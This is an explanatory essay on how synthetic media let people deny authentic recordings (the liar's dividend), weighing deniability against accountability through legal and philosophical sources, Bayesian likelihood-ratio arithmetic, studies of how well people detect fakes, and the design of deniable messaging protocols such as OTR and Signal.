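# Synthetic media, plausible deniability and accountability

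## Who gains when a recording can be denied

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that artificial intelligence (AI) has generated or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say. Convincing fakes are now cheap to make, and the public knows they exist. A person who appears in a damaging recording can therefore claim that it is fake, and people who cannot check will have some reason to wonder whether that is true.

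Suppose a woman's former partner threatens to send her colleagues an intimate video of her unless she pays him, and a bystander films a police commander beating a prisoner. The woman and the commander each say the video is fake. Both videos are real, but the denials are believable because anyone could have faked such videos. Most people would probably want her lie to succeed and his to fail, but it is far from obvious that doubt about recordings can help her without helping him.

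### The basic terms

*What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (2025) collects differing definitions of "deepfake" from research papers. Many make deception part of the meaning, and some cover only human faces while others include any realistic synthetic image or sound. These differences matter little when someone denies a recording. The person may say that an enemy cloned the voice, swapped the face or edited the file, and in each case the listener has to decide whether the recording is genuine.

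A person has plausible deniability when they can disown an act or statement and the available evidence does not refute them. The computer scientist Michael Roe observed in *Cryptography and evidence* (2010), written as a Cambridge thesis in 1997, that anyone can deny anything, but a lie is effective only if it fits the known facts. In the situation he described, one party wants to deny an event that happened, and an adversary wants to demonstrate it to a third party. The denier has a false account that is consistent with everything the adversary can present, and has hidden or destroyed whatever would contradict it. On this description, deniability depends on the state of the evidence, and a new witness or a phone's location log can quickly end it.

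In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article on European government, Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences, which range from prison to a ruined public image. Openness alone is not accountability, because nobody in particular may be scrutinising what is open.

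A recording matters at the first step of this process because it gives the forum information that the actor would not have volunteered. A successful denial stops the process there, so the commander does not have to justify the beating while people are still arguing about whether it happened.

Under this definition, the two liars also differ in what they owe. The commander owes an account of how he treats prisoners, but the woman owes her colleagues no account of her sex life, and her former partner is not a forum with any right to demand one. Other cases are less clear. Bovens notes that British and American politicians have had to answer politically even for their sexual conduct, so whether a minister owes an account of what an intimate recording shows depends on what one thinks ministers owe the public.

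### Two origins of the debate

Cryptographers were the first to study deniability closely, and they mostly regarded it as a protection. Engineers in the field had been working on the opposite property, non-repudiation, in which a digital signature lets anyone verify who signed a message, so the signer cannot credibly disown it. Roe pointed out that every security service is also a threat from another participant's point of view. A merchant wants proof of what a customer ordered, but the customer may not want the merchant to pass a reliable record of it to advertisers.

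*Deniable Encryption*, a 1997 paper by Canetti, Dwork and colleagues, considers an adversary who intercepts an encrypted message and later demands that the sender reveal how she produced it. A deniable scheme lets her hand over false information that makes the message appear to have had different contents. Work of this kind contributed to the deniable messaging protocols that Signal and WhatsApp now use.

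In most of this literature, the person who denies is the user the system should protect, and the person who wants proof is the attacker. Technical papers conventionally describe Alice and Bob exchanging messages while Eve tries to listen, and readers are meant to side with Alice and Bob. Roe asked whether the designer should sometimes have helped Eve instead, and concluded that nobody could say without knowing who the three people were and what they were doing.

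The second origin is in law. In February 2018, the American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron published *Deepfakes*, a short article mostly about people believing things that never happened. But in one passage they warned that awareness of deepfakes might give the public "a ready excuse to disregard unwelcome evidence". Their concern there was with listeners who would rather not believe something, and the article does not use the phrase "liar's dividend".

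Chesney and Citron's *Deep Fakes* (2019), published in the *California Law Review*, describes the liar's dividend, which is the benefit a person gains by falsely calling authentic evidence fake when fakes are known to exist. Chesney and Citron considered this harm different in kind from the others they surveyed, because it can occur without anyone making a deepfake. They added that the dividend grows as efforts to teach the public about deepfakes succeed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states slightly more precisely that a denial is credible in proportion to how common people believe fabrication to be.

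In 2019, Chesney and Citron asked readers to imagine a person denouncing an authentic video as fake, but had no such case to report. They were also concerned about privacy, and warned in the same article that fear of deepfakes could push people to record their entire lives as an alibi.

*Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a survey of the field, lists "evidentiary erosion" separately from the liar's dividend. Erosion is the gradual process by which authentic recordings become easier for listeners to dismiss. The liar's dividend is the deliberate use of that uncertainty by public figures. Erosion can damage a true accusation even when the accused has said nothing.

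The cryptographers and the lawyers were describing similar positions with different people in mind. The two settings also differ in practice. Deniability in a messaging app is a design choice about what participants can prove about one another's messages, but nobody chose it for recordings. Synthetic media weaken the evidence from every camera and microphone at once, including those that strangers point at the police.

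### Whom a denial has to persuade

A denial has to persuade a particular audience. Bovens counts at least five kinds of forum to which a public official may answer: political forums such as voters, parliaments and the media; courts; auditors and inspectors; professional peers; and interest groups, clients and the wider public. They seek different information and apply different standards, so they can reach different verdicts on the same conduct. Private people also face judgment from others not on that list, especially employers and families, and in some countries a security service.

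How closely an audience looks makes a large difference to whether a forgery is believed. Leiken and Park (2025), in *On the Credibility of Deniable Communication in Court*, give the example of a photograph with one woman's head pasted onto another's body. It looks right at first glance, but the editing marks show when a viewer zooms in. It might pass as a personal post to a small audience on Instagram, but scrutiny would probably expose it if it reached the national news, and it would be unlikely to survive a police investigation or a trial. Leiken and Park call the bar that a forgery must clear its threshold of believability, which depends on who is trying to convince whom, and in what context. Something similar should hold for false denials, which can last a long time among people who will never examine the recording but are much less likely to survive once experts and witnesses become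 involved.

Audiences also differ in what they do when they remain unsure. A criminal court must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt, so a defendant only has to create one, although Leiken and Park stress that the mere possibility of forgery seldom helps a party much in court. An employer with many applicants, however, can reject one because of a doubt. Chesney and Citron observe in *Deep Fakes* that it is cheaper and less risky to hire somebody whose reputation hasn't been damaged in this way. They also imagine a sports team that passes over a promising player because a compromising video came out as the draft began. An employer who thinks such a video is as likely to be real as fake may well choose another candidate, in which case the applicant's denial has failed. A security service that is prepared to detain people on suspicion may not need to decide whether a recording is real.

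Many voters have already taken a side, and a politician who denies a recording may only need to give supporters a reason to stay. Families have knowledge that no expert has, as when a husband may recognise the hotel room in a recording.

A person's reputation also affects whether people believe their denial. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines a case from Sudan in which a public figure named Ardol tweeted that footage was AI-generated and that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice. Investigations showed that the recording was authentic. Many people who replied judged the claim by Ardol's reputation, and one told him, "If you say something, be able to stand by it." The replies showed less trust in this false denial than in an actual deepfake the study used for comparison. The comparison is only suggestive because it covers one tweet in each case, but it is some evidence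 that falsely calling a recording a deepfake does not work for everyone.

### True denials and false ones

A person gains a liar's dividend only by denying a recording that is authentic. Listeners often cannot tell this from a truthful denial of a fabricated recording, because both use the same words.

The doubt that liars exploit therefore also helps honest people. *Deep Fakes* describes blackmailers who use fabricated videos against victims with little or nothing to hide, and who succeed because the victims doubt they could convincingly debunk the fake. Such victims need an audience that accepts how good forgeries have become. A campaign that persuaded people to trust video again would hurt the commander, but also everyone whom a forger had framed. Separating the two groups would require a way to tell authentic recordings from fabricated ones.

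The cryptographers' examples suggest that some false denials deserve protection. Plausible deniability, as Roe describes it, protects only false denials, because the event always did happen. One of Roe's examples is an employer who pressures job applicants to hand over their medical records. Roe suggested giving patients copies that only they could verify, and permission to lie about the contents to anyone who had no right to see them. Many people would defend an applicant who used that permission to lie, and the blackmailed woman is in much the same position.

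Chesney and Citron describe a person who falsely denies an accusation and forges evidence to contradict it, such as an altered video. They consider this a high-risk strategy because somebody may expose the forgery. A person who instead calls the authentic recording fake needs no technical skill and leaves no forged file to find.

### The case for deniability

The best argument for deniability is that it can protect people from coercion. In a secret ballot, a voter can tell the local boss whatever the boss wants to hear, and because the boss cannot check, he has less reason to make threats. Roe treated this as a form of plausible deniability and applied the same logic to medical records. By the same reasoning, if everyone who received an intimate video assumed it was probably fake, threatening to send one would have little force. Fewer people would make the threat, which would protect even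 those who never had to deny anything.

A second argument is that doubt about recordings would restore some of the freedom with which people used to talk, without anyone having to give up their phone. Leiken and Park describe the cryptographer's ideal as a walk in the woods, a conversation that leaves no record, so an outsider has only the word of those who were there. Phones and cameras have made such conversations rarer. Leiken and Park cite research in which people spoke less freely when they knew that others could monitor them.

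Defenders can add that accountability never depended on unforgeable evidence. Witnesses could always lie and letters could always be forged, yet courts reach verdicts by asking who produced the evidence, what else supports it and what each party stands to gain. If that is right, the commander's denial should fail in court, where it matters most.

Public figures sometimes have a legitimate need for deniability, as ordinary people do. During the 2017 French election, hackers whom Chesney and Citron identify as Russian stole many documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, altered some and released them. Macron's team had planted false documents in its own system, which made the whole release harder to trust. Chesney and Citron give several other reasons why the operation had little effect, including the hackers' poor timing, so it is unclear how much the decoys contributed.

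The coercion argument has one serious gap, because it requires the audience, or at least the person making the threat, to be in real doubt about whether the recording is authentic. Leiken and Park note that being able to produce a false version means little if the other side has independent reasons to think it has the true one. A former partner who made the video knows it is real, and the woman's colleagues may believe it because of who sent it.

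### The case for accountability

The opposing argument is that general doubt harms some people more than others. Before bystanders had cameras, if a prisoner and a commander gave conflicting accounts, the commander was usually believed. A video could change that, but if people stop trusting videos, the dispute is again one person's word against another's. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron expected this to favour those in power, because where truth becomes a matter of opinion, power flows to the people whose opinions are most prominent.

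A denial is also much easier to make than to answer. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), an article about the International Criminal Court, describes a commander who says someone cloned the voice on a recording of an unlawful order. Even if the judges don't believe him, the claim can help him by delaying the case, forcing both sides into an expensive argument between experts, and reducing the weight the evidence finally carries. Victims' lawyers and human rights groups have to find the time and money to respond.

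Denial may do the most harm to people who have recorded their own suffering. Mahsa Alimardani and Afsaneh Rigot (2026) describe one case in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*. On February 28, 2026, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Iranian authorities put the dead at around 170, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated. Later checks confirmed that it was authentic. Alimardani and Rigot conclude that the victims had to prove that their deaths and grief were real.

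Saeed Ismail, a displaced man from northern Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family. Strangers decided that he was AI-generated because the embroidered text on his blanket was garbled, as it often is on mass-produced textiles, and he spent hours insisting that he was real.

The people responsible for the harm did not make the false claim in either of these cases. The cases show how readily onlookers will dismiss authentic images, which is closer to evidentiary erosion than to the liar's dividend. They do not establish that anyone escaped punishment as a result. Still, the Iranian government had long dismissed evidence of its violence as foreign fabrication, and after the school strike the same habit of disbelief worked against Iranian civilians.

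*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a reason to think denial could be the larger political problem. Research on fake news suggests that it mostly reaches people who already agree with it and changes few minds. If deepfakes behave the same way, their main effect on voters is to give them an excuse to disbelieve genuine recordings. The research it relies on dates from 2017, before convincing deepfakes were common, so the comparison may not hold. Experiments are needed to find out whether false denials change people's opinions.

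Much of the disagreement is about corroboration, the independent evidence such as witnesses, logs or other footage that supports or contradicts a recording. An intimate video usually has very little, because the events took place in private. A beating in a police station should have more, such as a duty roster, a medical report and other officers who were in the building. Doubt about recordings would therefore protect the woman in the video more than the police commander, which is roughly what defenders of deniability hope for. But the commander's department keeps the roster and the other officers work for him, so he may be able to keep that evidence from coming out.

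## How the possibility of forgery changes what a recording proves

A convincing video of a beating may be a recording of a real beating or a forgery. How much it proves depends on how likely such a video would be if the beating happened, compared with how likely it would be if it didn't. Bayes' rule gives an exact way to combine that comparison with what a viewer believed beforehand.

### The arithmetic

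Write E for the alleged event and R for the appearance of a convincing recording of it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the probability that the event happened, given the recording, as P(R | E) × P(E) / P(R). The probability that it did not happen is P(R | not E) × P(not E) / P(R). Dividing the first by the second cancels P(R) and leaves

P(E | R) / P(not E | R) = P(E) / P(not E) × P(R | E) / P(R | not E)

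The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are the odds a viewer gave the event before seeing the recording. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the recording is if the event happened than if it did not.

The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody knows the true likelihood ratio for recordings in general. Suppose prisoners make 10,000 allegations of beatings by police commanders, and 1,000 of them are true. Half of the true beatings are caught on video, which gives 500 authentic videos. If forging a video takes a film crew, only one in 2,000 of the 9,000 false allegations comes with a fake, which gives four or five fakes. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.0005, or 1,000, and someone who sees one of these videos can be 99% sure that the beating happened.

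If forgery becomes easy and one false allegation in 20 comes with a fake, there are still 500 authentic videos, but also 450 forged ones. The ratio drops to 10, and the same viewer should be only 53% sure, even though the authentic videos themselves have not changed.

That viewer began with a prior of 10%. Viewers who began elsewhere lose different amounts of confidence:

| Belief before the recording | After it, ratio of 1,000 | After it, ratio of 10 | Ratio of 10, plus corroboration with a ratio of 20 |
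|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 9% | 67% |
| 10% | 99% | 53% | 96% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 91% | 99.5% |

Easy forgery lowers the odds that every viewer assigns to the event after seeing the recording by a factor of 100. A viewer who already thought the event as likely as not loses little confidence, because the recording gave her far more proof than she needed. A viewer who started at 1% loses much more, because she needed nearly all of that proof. Doubt about recordings therefore helps people the audience already trusted more than people it already suspected. This pattern has a limit, since a viewer who put the chance at one in a million would not have believed the recording even if forgery were difficult. With these two ratios, the loss of belief is greatest for a prior of about 1%.

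A prior reflects what the audience already believes, which may be wrong about the person in the recording. Many viewers would start near 1% for a police commander with a clean record, whatever the prisoner told them. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, notes that smartphone videos of police brutality against Black people in the United States gave marginalised groups a way to confront a disbelieving public. For an accuser whom nobody believes, the fall in viewers' confidence from 91% to 9% removes most of the video's value as evidence.

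What an intimate video shows is less surprising. Colleagues may find it quite likely that a woman once let a partner film her. If they start near 50%, they will still be 91% sure of it after seeing the video, even with doubts about whether it is real. In this respect, those doubts protect her less than they protect the commander. They also do less to protect an innocent man with a record of violence whom somebody frames with a forged video. Viewers will mostly disbelieve his true denial, even if they know all about deepfakes.

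Survey researchers can also lower the ratio deliberately to protect respondents. In a method called randomized response, some answers are determined by chance, so no single answer incriminates the person who gave it.

### What corroboration adds

Independent evidence multiplies the odds again. Suppose a hospital record of matching injuries turns up in 40% of cases where a beating happened and in 2% of cases where it did not. That ratio of 20 raises the viewer at 53% back to about 96%. Evidence can also lower the estimate. If a border stamp placing the commander abroad that day is 20 times more probable when he is innocent, it would cut the 53% to about 5%.

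Multiplying the ratios works only if the second piece of evidence is independent of the first, meaning that whoever forged one would not easily have produced the other. Rini describes a 2016 case in which a reporter accused Donald Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm. The campaign replied that none of the more than 100 journalists and cameras present had captured it. Reporters then found two videos from different angles that showed him doing it. The second video was strong evidence because nobody could have made a matching fake overnight. Once a forger can produce a second angle as easily as the first, a second anonymous clip has a ratio close to 1 and adds almost nothing. A hospital record or a named witness is more useful, because forging a video produces neither.

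Missing corroboration also counts against a recording, but only where a viewer would expect to find corroboration. If investigators search the hospital's files and find no record of injuries, the viewer should lower their estimate from 53% to about 40%. If the commander's department holds the files and would bury an incriminating one, the lack of a record should barely change the estimate. Otherwise, the viewer would be treating a successful cover-up as evidence of innocence.

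Finding such evidence takes work, and *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* points out that generating a fake takes fewer resources than thoroughly authenticating a recording. Cameras that cryptographically sign footage as they record it are meant to make the recording itself stronger evidence.

### People whom others often forge

A recording's likelihood ratio is the chance that it would appear if the event happened, divided by the chance that a convincing fake would appear if it did not. The first chance is at most 1, so the ratio cannot exceed one divided by the second. If one innocent person in 20 would face such a fake, the ratio is at most 20, even if a camera was certain to record the real event. The chance of a fake differs greatly between people. A recording of a shop assistant should count for more than one of a head of government, who has well-funded enemies and thousands of hours of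 public footage for a forger to work from. A shop assistant usually has neither.

Rini imagined an audio tape, released late in the 2020 American campaign, on which Trump seemed to collude with Russian intelligence. She did not admire Trump and thought such collusion plausible, but wrote that she would have had serious doubts about the tape because so many people in America and abroad had a motive to fake it. Forgers tend to choose targets whom the public already suspects, so a recording of such a person is weaker evidence, which partly offsets the disadvantage of being suspected. If fakes of a politician are so common that the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 2, a viewer who thought the accusation 50% likely before seeing the recording would think it 67% likely afterwards, instead of 91%.

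The kind of recording also matters. Rini cites a count by the security firm Deeptrace, which found about 15,000 deepfakes online in the summer of 2019, 96% of them pornographic. The count is old, but if intimate fakes are still much more common than fakes of police violence, a viewer should give an intimate video the lower ratio. This would help the blackmailed woman, but only because strangers make such videos of women who never filmed anything.

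### What a denial is worth

The same rule applies to a denial, which is also evidence. Its ratio is the chance that a guilty person would deny the recording divided by the chance that an innocent person would. Suppose innocent people always deny a fake. When claiming forgery sounded absurd, perhaps only one guilty person in five tried it, so the ratio was 0.2 and a denial was real evidence of innocence. If 95% of guilty people now claim forgery, the ratio is 0.95, and a denial lowers a viewer's estimate of the probability of guilt only from 53% to 51%.

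When every innocent person denies a recording, silence becomes more damaging, so the guilty have good reason to deny it too. Simply saying "that is a deepfake" should therefore persuade almost nobody. The denier benefits because the possibility of forgery makes the recording weaker evidence. A denial can still matter if it makes people consider forgery when they otherwise wouldn't have.

Listeners can reasonably give more weight to a denial that includes details, especially once somebody has confirmed them. A man who says he was in another city that evening has given others something to check, so a guilty person takes a risk by saying it.

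All this describes how a careful viewer would reason, but real viewers may greatly overestimate or underestimate how common forgery is. If fakes are rare but the news often reports on them, viewers will discount authentic recordings too heavily.

### How well people can tell

A viewer who can recognise fakes should be able to recover some of the lost proof. If she classifies both real and fake recordings correctly 75% of the time, she is three times as likely to judge a video real when it is real as when it is fake (75% against 25%), so that judgement raises her confidence from 53% to 77%. If she is right only half the time, her judgement is no better than a guess and her confidence stays at 53%.

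Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that asked people to tell AI-generated content from human-made content. Seventeen reported no confidence that people do better than chance, while six reported that people do. Ramos considered the studies too different to combine into one figure. The review's weighted average of 58% covers only written work, such as personal statements, manuscripts and essays, and should not be applied to recordings.

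People beat chance in all three voice studies, but only three of the seven image results were clearly above chance. In one voice study, 36 Korean listeners classified about 75% of the voices correctly. In one image study, 104 adults recognised about 64% of the AI-generated pictures overall, but only 29% of those from a generator called FLUX.1-dev, so an average can hide a much lower detection rate for a particular tool. Another study found that some people are consistently better than others at spotting generated faces.

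None of the 30 studies tested video alone. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (2025), a review of the evidence on deepfakes and persuasion, cites earlier work by Nils Köbis and colleagues on video. People in that work could not tell deepfake videos from real ones better than chance, and they overestimated their ability to do so. Generators have improved since then. It seems safest to assume that hearing a voice helps ordinary viewers a little in detecting a fake, but that they cannot rely on sight to detect a good fake video.

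### Do recordings carry less information?

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, the philosopher Don Fallis (2020) reached much the same model using Brian Skyrms's account of information. On this account, a signal carries information about a state of the world if the signal is more likely when that state holds than when it does not, and the bigger the difference, the more information it carries. Deepfakes make it more likely that a video of an event will exist even if the event never happened. Videos in general, including truthful ones, therefore carry less information than they used to. This matters, Fallis explains in *Seeing is not believing*, because people cannot always be there to see things for themselves, and video is often the next best thing.

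This is the same fall in the likelihood ratio. It is hard to dispute that recordings become weaker evidence once convincing fakes are more common, but how much weaker is a separate question. A recording with a ratio of 10 is still considerable evidence, and the fall makes little difference to a viewer who has an open mind or a good witness.

In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) accept that deepfakes may raise the rate of false positives but doubt that the damage will be serious. They compare recordings with signals between animals, which stay reliable although cheats exist. Harmless milk snakes copy the coloured bands of venomous coral snakes, and predators still avoid the bands. Several things keep such signals reliable, including a common interest between sender and receiver, the difficulty of faking or the effort and resources it takes, and the punishment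 of cheats. Receivers may also do well to keep responding when fakes are common, if being fooled does little harm and ignoring a true signal does a lot. Pollinating insects, for example, can visit many flowers without pollen and lose little.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga concede that some of these safeguards may be weakening, and the difficulty of faking plainly is, now that video is easy to generate. They also argue that cheats depend on the system they exploit, since predators would ignore the bands if harmless mimics became too numerous, and mimicry would stop protecting them. This should restrain a forger who wants people to believe his video, but not someone who wants people to disbelieve an authentic one. The commander would benefit if everyone stopped trusting video, and so would a government that floods the internet with contradictory fakes until the public gives up on finding out what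 happened.

### Recordings as a backstop

Rini argues that the larger loss is to testimony, or what people tell one another. Most of what anyone knows comes from testimony, and she calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" that keeps it honest. Sometimes a recording corrects a false statement. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until he had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the investigation. More often, she thinks, recordings prevent false statements, because people speak more carefully about public events that somebody may have filmed.

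Rini fears a series of "backstop crises", in which an important recording appears, its subject calls it a deepfake, and the dispute is never clearly resolved. After enough of these, people would treat recordings as they treat paintings, which are only as reliable as whoever made them. Rini argues that recordings would then be just another form of testimony and could no longer correct or regulate it. Speakers would have less reason to be truthful, and people who don't know them would have less reason to trust what they say.

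The argument's claim that only one class of evidence can correct the rest looks too strong. Under Bayes' rule, there is no such class. A recording with a likelihood ratio of 10 can still outweigh a witness with a ratio of 3, and witnesses often correct each other.

The preventive effect is more serious because the worked example assumed that the reliability of corroboration was fixed. If witnesses lie more once no tape can expose them, their ratio falls along with that of the recording, and corroboration would be weakest when people most needed it. Suppose the ratio for a witness's word fell from 20 to 4. The viewer at 53% would then rise to only 82%, instead of 96%.

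Rini gives examples of this effect but no measurements. She only suspects that people have lied less since recording became widespread, and she calls her account of the consequences speculative. In 2020 she wrote that people might have little reason to trust strangers' testimony "within a few years", which seems to have been too soon.

The backstop also covers only public events, as she says herself, because that is where people expect cameras. Most people do not expect anyone to record what they say at home, so losing the backstop would damage knowledge of what police officers do in the street more than knowledge of what couples do in private.

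### Trust as a social practice

In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023), Joshua Habgood-Coote argues that Rini misdescribes what is at risk. In his view, people trusted photographs and videos because they relied on a practice of taking, editing and publishing pictures in which other people punished cheating, not simply because a machine made them. Someone who reads a thermometer similarly relies on the people who designed and maintain it, usually without knowing who they are. People had already broken the rules for video with misleading edits and false captions, so he concludes that deepfakes make an imperfect practice somewhat worse but do not change the kind of knowledge that recordings provide.

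Much of the support comes from history. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of people with supposed spirits, a New York newspaper asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later, the Paris photographer Eugène Appert sold faked pictures of atrocities by the defeated Commune. He had posed actors, replaced their heads with those of Communards, and pasted the figures onto street scenes. In 1898, an editor of a photography magazine wrote that everybody faked photographs.

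News photography became more trustworthy after that, although photographs had not become harder to fake. Reporters, and then press photographers, built a professional identity around accuracy and turned "faker" into an insult. Habgood-Coote concludes that professional norms like these may also do more than detection software to remedy the problem of deepfakes.

The model supports the claim that the change is one of degree, since the ratio was never infinite and 1,000 may be too high for the past. It also shows how rules could help, because each forger they deter lowers the chance that a recording exists without the event. But part of Habgood-Coote's argument is weaker now, because it relied on the poor quality of deepfakes at the time, such as one of Volodymyr Zelensky from 2022 with the head off-centre on the neck, and on the skill needed to make good ones.

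Professional rules also deter only people whose careers depend on following them. A press photographer who fakes a picture may never work again, but a blackmailer or a foreign intelligence service does not face that risk. The same video might therefore deserve a ratio near 1,000 if a news agency shot it and 10 or less if it came from an anonymous account. The bystander who filmed the commander has no editor or professional reputation, so viewers have little reason to trust her video more than the anonymous one unless an organisation that has both checks it and vouches for it.

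## Messaging protocols designed so that transcripts can be forged

In a deniable messaging system, the recipient of a message can be certain who wrote it but cannot prove it to anyone else. Signal and WhatsApp have brought such systems into wide use, so there is some evidence about whether being able to deny a message helps people.

### Off-the-Record messaging

Older tools for private email, such as PGP, attach a digital signature to each message. The sender, Alice, makes the signature with her private key, and others can check it with her public key. The signature proves to the recipient, Bob, that Alice wrote the message, but it also proves this to a thief who copies his mailbox or a journalist to whom he forwards the message. In 2004, Borisov, Goldberg and Brewer argued in *Off-the-Record Communication, or, Why Not To Use PGP* that most social conversation online should leave no such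 proof. Their protocol, Off-the-Record messaging (OTR), assures Bob that Alice wrote a message without her signing it.

An OTR conversation begins with a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a standard way for two people to agree on a secret over a line that others can hear. Alice picks a secret number x and sends g^x, and Bob picks y and sends g^y, where g is a public number and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Each raises the value they received to the power of their own secret number, so both get g^(xy). An eavesdropper who sees only g^x and g^y cannot feasibly compute it. Alice and Bob sign these opening values with their long-term keys so that each knows who is at the other end, but they sign nothing after that.

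Both programs then derive an authentication key from the shared secret. Alice's program combines each message with this key to compute a short code, called a tag, and sends the tag with the message. Bob's program repeats the calculation. If the tags match, the sender had the key. Bob knows that only he and Alice have the key and that he did not write the message, so Alice must have written it. If he later shows the message, the tag and the key to a journalist, she can conclude only that one of the two wrote it, because Bob could have computed the tag himself.

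OTR then widens the set of people who could have written the message. The programs agree on new keys throughout the conversation and publish the authentication keys they have finished with. Borisov (2014) explained in *Value of deniability* that they do this progressively and with a delay. By the time a key is public, Bob has already checked the messages that used it, so nobody can use it to deceive him. But from then on, anyone could have made the tags on those messages.

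A forger also needs text that decrypts properly, so OTR uses a form of encryption that outsiders can alter. The program combines the message M with a secret stream of bits K by exclusive-or, written ⊕, an operation that cancels itself when applied twice. The encrypted text is C = M ⊕ K. Someone who knows or guesses M can compute

C ⊕ M ⊕ M′ = K ⊕ M′

which is a correct encryption of a different message M′ of the same length. The forger never learns K. With the published authentication key he can then attach a valid tag, and "meet at 6" becomes "meet at 9".

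These protocols still use signatures at the start of a conversation. The developer Daniel Kahn Gillmor pointed out in *The legal utility of deniability in secure chat* that Bob can still prove he communicated with someone who controlled Alice's key, although he can't prove what she said. Being able to deny what she said is little help to a whistleblower whose employer would dismiss her for talking to a journalist at all.

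### Signal's key exchange

Signal's predecessor, TextSecure, used a compact derivative of OTR. Moxie Marlinspike, one of Signal's designers, doubted in *Simplifying OTR deniability* (moxie0, 2013) that publishing old keys made much practical difference. Signal instead gets deniability from how a conversation starts.

Suppose Alice has a long-term secret a and Bob has a long-term secret b, and g^a and g^b are public. For a new conversation, Alice picks a short-term secret x, and Bob has a short-term secret y ready. Their apps combine three Diffie–Hellman values into one key:

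g^(ay), g^(bx) and g^(xy)

Alice can compute all three from her own secrets and Bob's public values, and Bob can compute them from his secrets and her public values. An impostor who contacts Bob cannot compute g^(ay), because that requires knowing a or y. Bob therefore knows he is talking to Alice, even though she has signed nothing.

Bob can also fake the whole exchange. He makes up x, and since he knows b and y and can look up g^a, he can compute all three values. The result looks like a conversation Alice began, so unlike in OTR, the cryptography does not prove she ever contacted him. *Is Cryptographic Deniability Sufficient?* (Reitinger, Malkin and colleagues, 2023) adds that a stranger who makes up both x and y can forge a conversation between two people without knowing either one's long-term secret. That is true of the basic calculation, but in Signal the recipient signs some short-term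 keys in advance, and a stranger cannot produce Bob's signature.

In *Real-World Deniability in Messaging* (2025), Collins, Colombo and Huguenin-Dumittan object that the proofs that account for those signed keys show only that a forger must exist, not how to build one. Their larger objection is that such proofs cover only the cryptographic material, while a real message also passes through a server and ends up on a phone.

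### What the server and the certificates give away

By default, Alice's app logs in to Signal's server with an identity and a password. The server puts her encrypted message in an envelope with her identity and a timestamp, and passes it on to Bob. If the server is honest and Bob's app is unmodified, a message that appears under Alice's name came from her account. To deny sending it, she can claim only that Bob changed the messages stored on his device. According to Collins and colleagues, changing them takes basic technical knowledge on a desktop computer, where the app keeps the database key in an unprotected file, and advanced knowledge on a phone.

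Signal also has a sealed sender feature, which hides the sender's identity from the server and normally operates between people who have each other as contacts. Alice's app regularly fetches a certificate signed by Signal, containing her identity, phone number and an expiry date. The app encrypts the certificate along with each message, and Bob's app checks it. The server no longer authenticates Alice as the sender, so Bob could in principle send himself a forged message in her name. But he would need one of her current certificates, which he could get only if she had recently written to him or to an accomplice. The certificate is therefore evidence of recent contact, and the key exchange had avoided creating such evidence.

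In both cases, how plausibly Alice can deny a message depends on Bob's computer skills, which she can't control. Her denial is believable if Bob is a programmer, but probably not if he needs help installing an app.

### The 2014 dispute

In December 2014, people on a public mailing list about secure messaging argued for five days over whether deniability helps anyone. Yadav, Gosain and Seamons (2023), in *Cryptographic Deniability*, later counted 81 messages from 19 experts in the debate. The developer Mike Hearn (2014), in *Value of deniability*, began by linking to a newspaper story about a man accused of rape who had relied on text messages in his defence. He thought a conversation was private enough if only its two participants could release it, and that being able to prove what somebody said was often valuable.

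Eleanor Saitta (2014) asked whether any judge had ever accepted cryptographic deniability, and called its legal value "a fiction from the cryptographic community". Jacob Appelbaum (2014), who had testified for the defence, thought one had in the hacking trials of Per Gottfrid Svartholm Warg, a founder of the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay. By Appelbaum's account, a co-defendant disputed parts of some chat logs, with mixed success. However, the logs were ordinary text files on a computer that other people had apparently broken into, and nobody asked how easily a protocol allowed forgery. The case shows that tampering can matter in court, but it is not an example of a judge accepting the deniability that OTR or a similar protocol offers.

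Hearn struggled to think of a use for deniability that did not involve lying in court. He wanted messages to be undeniable by default, because people would take a request to switch on a signing mode as a sign of distrust, and they usually discover that they need proof only after trusting the wrong person. Appelbaum replied that no journalist's source would use such a system, and that someone could use spyware on a phone to frame its owner with an undeniable record. When Hearn said that proof can help as well as harm, Appelbaum answered that the two do not balance because power is unequal.

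Appelbaum had also said that he did not sign his own email. Hearn pointed out that Gmail had signed it for him, using the anti-spoofing standard DKIM.

Another participant gave the example of haggling with a car dealer, where neither side would want the other to have an undeniable transcript to show to third parties. Saitta thought confidentiality already covered this. That seems wrong if the dealer publishes the chat, since encryption protects a conversation only from people outside it.

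Gillmor had reported the year before on a workshop where lawyers and technologists discussed the same question. Participants saw some use for deniability when lawyers bargain over what evidence to admit. If it is unclear who has handled a transcript, the defence can suggest tampering, and a signature would take that argument away. But many doubted that jurors would understand the point, or could tell an honest expert from an opposing one who misdescribed the protocol. Gillmor concluded that the legal value was "non-zero, but quite low", and that developers should spend their time making secure chat easier to use.

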